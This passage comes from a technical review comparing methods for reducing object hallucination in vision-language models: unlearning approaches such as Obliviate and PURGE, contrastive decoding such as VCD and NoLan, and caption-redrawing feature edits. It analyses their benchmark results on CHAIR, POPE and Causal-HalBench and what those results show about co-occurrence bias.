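The first term preserves the model's ordinary abilities, and the second makes the phrases less likely. The results are sensitive to the balance between them. In one comparison, raising α from 0.02 to 0.05 increased the share of responses with a made-up object from 38.0% to 49.8%.

The table shows results on Object HalBench, the captioning benchmark, and on POPEv2. The last column follows from the other published POPEv2 scores.

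| Model | Responses with a made-up object | Correct "no" to a masked object | Correct "yes" to a visible object |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (2023) | 46.7% → 34.7% | 49.0% → 84.2% | 95.4% → 82.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B (2023) | 44.7% → 33.0% | 51.0% → 77.4% | 94.4% → 83.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B (2024) | 17.7% → 16.3% | 66.2% → 80.0% | 92.8% → 85.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B (2024) | 15.7% → 15.3% | 77.8% → 90.4% | 96.2% → 92.2% |
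| Qwen2-VL-72B (2024) | 15.4% → 15.2% | 64.2% → 90.4% | 94.6% → 85.0% |

Obliviate made the models less likely to answer "yes" about any object, visible or not. The gain on masked objects was larger than the loss on visible ones, so the models improved overall, but part of the improvement is a general shift towards "no".

The benefit for captions nearly disappears in the newer models. These models made fewer errors to begin with, and Li and colleagues used only 2,000 captions for unlearning, compared with 12,000 for LLaVA-1.5. More captions helped LLaVA-1.5, so the newer models might also have improved further with 12,000. SENTINEL lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate on the same benchmark much further.

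Obliviate is a weak test of whether co-occurrence causes hallucinations, because Li and colleagues chose phrases to unlearn if they were false, regardless of whether the model had added an object that often appears with others in the scene or misrecognised a shape. Unlearning across LLaVA-NeXT-7B's whole network lowered its F1 on POPEv2 from 81.9% to 80.4%, while retraining only the output layer raised it to 83.4%. The researchers suggest that wider changes disrupt how the model generates text, which is a practical reason to change only the output layer.

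### Unlearning what a cue suggests

PURGE chooses its examples by co-occurrence, which makes it a better test. The version based on cues trains the model with questions such as "Is there a boat in the image?" and minimises

loss = −log p(yes | boat without water) + (2/β) × log[ 1 + (p/p₀)^β ]

Here p is the model's probability of "yes" for a picture of water without a boat, and p₀ is the original model's probability. The first term teaches the model to recognise boats outside their usual setting, and the second discourages it from inferring boats from water. At the setting used, β = 0.1, the second term weakens only slowly as p falls. When p is a hundredth of p₀, the term still pushes "yes" down with 77% of its original strength.

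The researchers used about 8,000 examples of each kind and went through them five times. They trained small added weights (LoRA) in the language model and, where the model has a separate projector, the projector too. The table gives the share of COCO captions with a made-up object:

| Model | Before | Language model adjusted | Projector adjusted too |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 41.2% | 29.1% | 11.3% |
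| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.4% | 20.2% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 36.2% | 20.7% | no separate projector |

These are large reductions in recent models. The extra gain from also adjusting the projector fits Hu and colleagues' view that entanglement starts there, although adjusting more weights might help wherever it starts. However, the CHAIR results don't include recall or caption length. Five rounds of training on one-word answers could make a model write shorter captions, which would lower CHAIR-s without changing how the model associates objects.

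Removing an association can, in principle, also make a model less accurate, because water really does make a boat more likely. In *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models*, unlearning corrected 940 of LLaVA-1.6's answers to 4,000 POPE questions and made only 12 correct answers wrong. Those 12 mostly concerned small, distant, hidden or ambiguous objects, for which Bayes' rule gives the surroundings the most weight.

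POPE's results for this method are doubtful, though. After unlearning, Qwen3-VL confirmed 99.2% of the objects labelled as present in the random setting, but Neuhaus and Hein found that 9.3% of POPE's "present" labels are wrong. A model that relied on the picture should have rejected many of those wrong labels. PURGE also trains on COCO's 2017 training set, which overlaps with POPE's pictures, so the model may have learned some of the answers.

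### Subtracting what the text alone suggests

Contrastive decoding leaves the weights unchanged. At each step, it compares the scores from a normal run with those from a run that has less visual information, and exaggerates the difference:

new score = s + α × (s − t)

Here s is a word's score with the picture, and t is its score in the weaker run. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) uses a distorted picture for the weaker run. *NoLan* uses no picture, so t measures the language prior.

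Suppose a caption can continue with "birds" or "ripples", the picture shows only ripples, and α is 1. The scores are invented:

| Case | Without the picture (birds, ripples) | With the picture | After contrast | Probability of "birds" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The picture gives no false sign of birds | 3, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 73% → 27% |
| Overlap with "airplane" adds 3 to "birds" | 3, 0 | 5, 1 | 7, 2 | 98% → 99% |

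In the first row, the preference for "birds" comes from the text, and the subtraction reverses it. In the second, the false signal comes from the picture. The formula doubles it along with any real visual evidence, so contrastive decoding can make visual entanglement worse.

A simple version of NoLan keeps α at 1. The fuller version, NoLan-Plus, raises α when the picture has little effect on the scores:

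α = 0.8 × [ tanh(1/γ) + 1 ]

where γ is the average of the two Kullback-Leibler divergences between the outputs with and without the picture. This adjustment has a narrow range. At the average divergences that the researchers measured, α is about 1.59 for wrong answers and 1.45 for correct ones.

The table compares the methods on COCO pictures with LLaVA-1.5-7B:

| Decoding | Present objects confirmed | False detections, random | Popular | Adversarial |
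|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 73% | 6.2% | 9.1% | 14.8% |
| VCD | 82–83% | 7.8% | 12.5% | 20.4% |
| NoLan-Plus | 76% | 2.1% | 4.9% | 9.1% |

VCD raised accuracy in all three settings, but only because the model recognised more real objects. It also reported more absent ones, and the increase was largest for objects that often appear with those in the image. We would expect this pattern from the second row of the invented example, although a general shift towards "yes" would also produce it. NoLan-Plus, by contrast, reduced false detections.

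Some of NoLan's gain may come from making the model's answers less random, rather than from reducing the influence of language priors. The baseline in this comparison samples its answers from the model's probabilities, so a model that is 80% sure of "no" will still say "yes" one time in five. With α = 1, NoLan's formula doubles the scores from the normal run, which would make the model 94% sure even if there were nothing to subtract. A baseline that always picks the more likely answer would remove this advantage.

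There is also a limit to what NoLan can correct in a yes-or-no test. Let s now be the lead of "yes" over "no" with the picture, and t the lead without it. The adjusted answer is "yes" when

s > α × t / (1 + α)

The right-hand side depends on the question and, in NoLan-Plus, on the size of the picture's effect. But t is the same for every picture, whether it shows an airplane or a kitchen, because the text-only run doesn't include the picture. That run can correct a general bias toward answering "yes" about birds, but it can't measure an association between birds and what a particular picture shows.

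One of NoLan's comparisons fits this account. When the question was worded differently, LLaVA-1.5-7B's baseline accuracy was much lower, and NoLan-Plus raised it by 14.0 points on random objects, 25.7 on popular ones and 25.6 on adversarial ones. The gain was about as large for popular objects, which are common in general, as for adversarial ones, which often appear with the objects in the picture.

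Captions are different because the text-only run includes the words already written. If these include "airplane", the run can measure how strongly that word suggests "birds". In one example, NoLan-Plus removes a made-up suitcase and truck from a caption for an image of a taxi. Results on larger sets are less encouraging. On a test of 96 open questions, NoLan-Plus lowered the share of answers with made-up content from 76% to 68%, or by about eight answers. Li and colleagues tested two similar methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions, and neither reduced the share of responses with a made-up object. The share rose from 46.7% to 47.4% with VCD and stayed at 46.7% with visual debias decoding, which nearly equalled NoLan-Plus on POPE.

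### Redrawing the caption as a picture

Shi and colleagues look for the error in the caption itself. Their method has LLaVA-1.5-7B describe a picture, then gives the caption to the text-to-image model FLUX.1-dev. If the caption mentions birds, the new picture will probably show them more clearly than any speck in the original. The vision encoder and projector process both pictures, and LLaVA writes a second caption while the program edits its internal state at the image positions in an early layer:

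K′ = K + α f(I) − β f(I′)

K is the internal vector at an image position, I is the original picture, I′ is the redrawn one, and f is the encoder and projector together. Both α and β are 0.1, so the edit adds a tenth of the difference between the pictures. That difference includes the birds, which are the intended change, and everything else that FLUX.1-dev drew differently, such as the angle of the airplane.

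| Version | CHAIR-s | CHAIR-i | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LLaVA-1.5-7B | 53.0% | 14.0% | 81.0% |
| Original picture added only | 51.4% | 14.2% | 80.6% |
| Redrawn picture subtracted only | 46.4% | 12.0% | 76.6% |
| Both, at 0.10 | 47.8% | 12.7% | 80.1% |
| Both, at 0.11 | 42.4% | 11.8% | 77.5% |

Subtracting the redrawn picture accounts for most of the reduction in hallucinated objects, and adding the original recovers most of the lost recall. With both set to 0.10, the average caption length stayed at about 92, so shorter captions don't explain the reduction. But the method is sensitive to its settings. CHAIR-s was 51.8% at 0.09, and it never fell below 50.8% in the other layers that Shi and colleagues tried. Results also varied between models. In InstructBLIP, CHAIR-s fell only from 57.4% to 56.4%, while CHAIR-i rose slightly. The drop was much larger in LLaVA-NeXT, but captions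 also became shorter and recall fell.

The redrawing could weaken the association between objects that often appear together in a way that Shi and colleagues do not test. If FLUX.1-dev tends to draw chairs when the caption mentions only a table, the subtraction will push LLaVA away from chairs too. But this would also make LLaVA more likely to overlook real chairs.

### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | Models tested | Work before use | Work for each picture |
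|---|---|---|---|
| PURGE | LLaVA-1.6, Qwen3-VL, Qwen3.5 (2024–2026) | Sorting or editing pictures, then five passes over 16,000 examples | None |
| Obliviate | LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT, Qwen2-VL (2023–2024) | 10 GPU-hours for LLaVA-NeXT-7B, against 26 for retraining the whole model | None |
| NoLan | Mainly LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL (2023) | None | A second, text-only run for every word |
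| Shi and colleagues' editing | LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP, LLaVA-NeXT, Cambrian (2023–2024) | None | A first caption, a generated picture and a second caption |

For a service that captions millions of pictures, retraining the model once soon costs less than generating an extra picture for each caption. The decoding methods suit people who can run a model but not retrain it. These methods still require access to the model's scores or internal state, which companies often do not provide when they offer a model only through an online service.

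PURGE is the only method here with results for models from 2025 or later. Obliviate had only a small effect on Qwen2-VL's captions, so gains on LLaVA-1.5 may not carry over to newer models.

### Whether common companions benefit most

Shi and colleagues' method raised POPE accuracy on COCO by 5.9 points for random objects, 6.0 for popular ones and 5.7 for adversarial ones. Nearly all of the gain came from recognising more real objects, as recall rose from 77% to between 87% and 90%. False detections rose from 9.7% to 11.4% on random objects and fell from 24.9% to 24.5% on adversarial ones. The method reduced made-up objects in captions, but its POPE results give no sign that it weakened the association.

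For NoLan-Plus, the answer depends on whether one counts percentage points or the share of errors removed. Each cell shows how far false detections fell on COCO, with the share in brackets:

| Model | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4.1 points (66%) | 4.1 (46%) | 5.7 (38%) |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 3.5 points (51%) | 2.6 (31%) | 2.6 (19%) |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 14.9 points (84%) | 16.2 (72%) | 17.8 (65%) |
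| InstructBLIP-13B | 7.1 points (62%) | 7.3 (41%) | 6.5 (29%) |

In all four models, NoLan-Plus removed a smaller share of the errors about objects that often appear with those in the image than of the errors about random objects. The gain in points was largest for the frequently co-occurring objects in only two of the four models. These results are consistent with the limit of the text-only run and suggest that much of the co-occurrence error on POPE comes from the image input.

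PURGE offers the most relevant comparisons, but its POPE results are not among them. Before unlearning, LLaVA-1.6 had false-detection rates of 20% on random objects, 14% on popular ones and about 0% on adversarial ones, the reverse of the usual order. The adversarial rate had almost no room to improve, so the paper's finding that accuracy rose least in that setting can't show whether unlearning weakened the association.

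Two other tests in the paper separate the association more directly. One asks about absent objects in pictures with and without the usual cue, such as water for a boat. The other uses Causal-HalBench, which replaces one companion of the absent object. The table shows how many points the false-detection rate fell after unlearning:

| Model | Cue present | Cue absent | Companion in place | Companion replaced |
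|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 27 | 25 | 12.2 | 10.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 17 | 17 | 11.1 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 11 | 10 | 8.2 | 7.1 |

Unlearning helped slightly more when the cue or companion was present in five of the six comparisons, but most of the improvement also appeared without it. On Causal-HalBench, LLaVA-1.6 improved by 12.2 points, and about 1.5 of those depended on the companion. The rest, nearly nine-tenths, came from a general improvement in judging whether an object is present.

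Another problem with the cue test is that its pictures come from the same COCO set that supplied the training examples, and the original models did remarkably badly on them. LLaVA-1.6 reported the absent object in 68% of the pictures with the cue and 55% of those without it, whereas Hosseini and colleagues, whose procedure PURGE borrows, measured 22% and 3% for the same model on COCO. If the questions or the scoring made the original models answer "yes" too often, unlearning may mostly have corrected that. This objection applies less to Causal-HalBench, where LLaVA-1.6 started at a more ordinary 18.9%.
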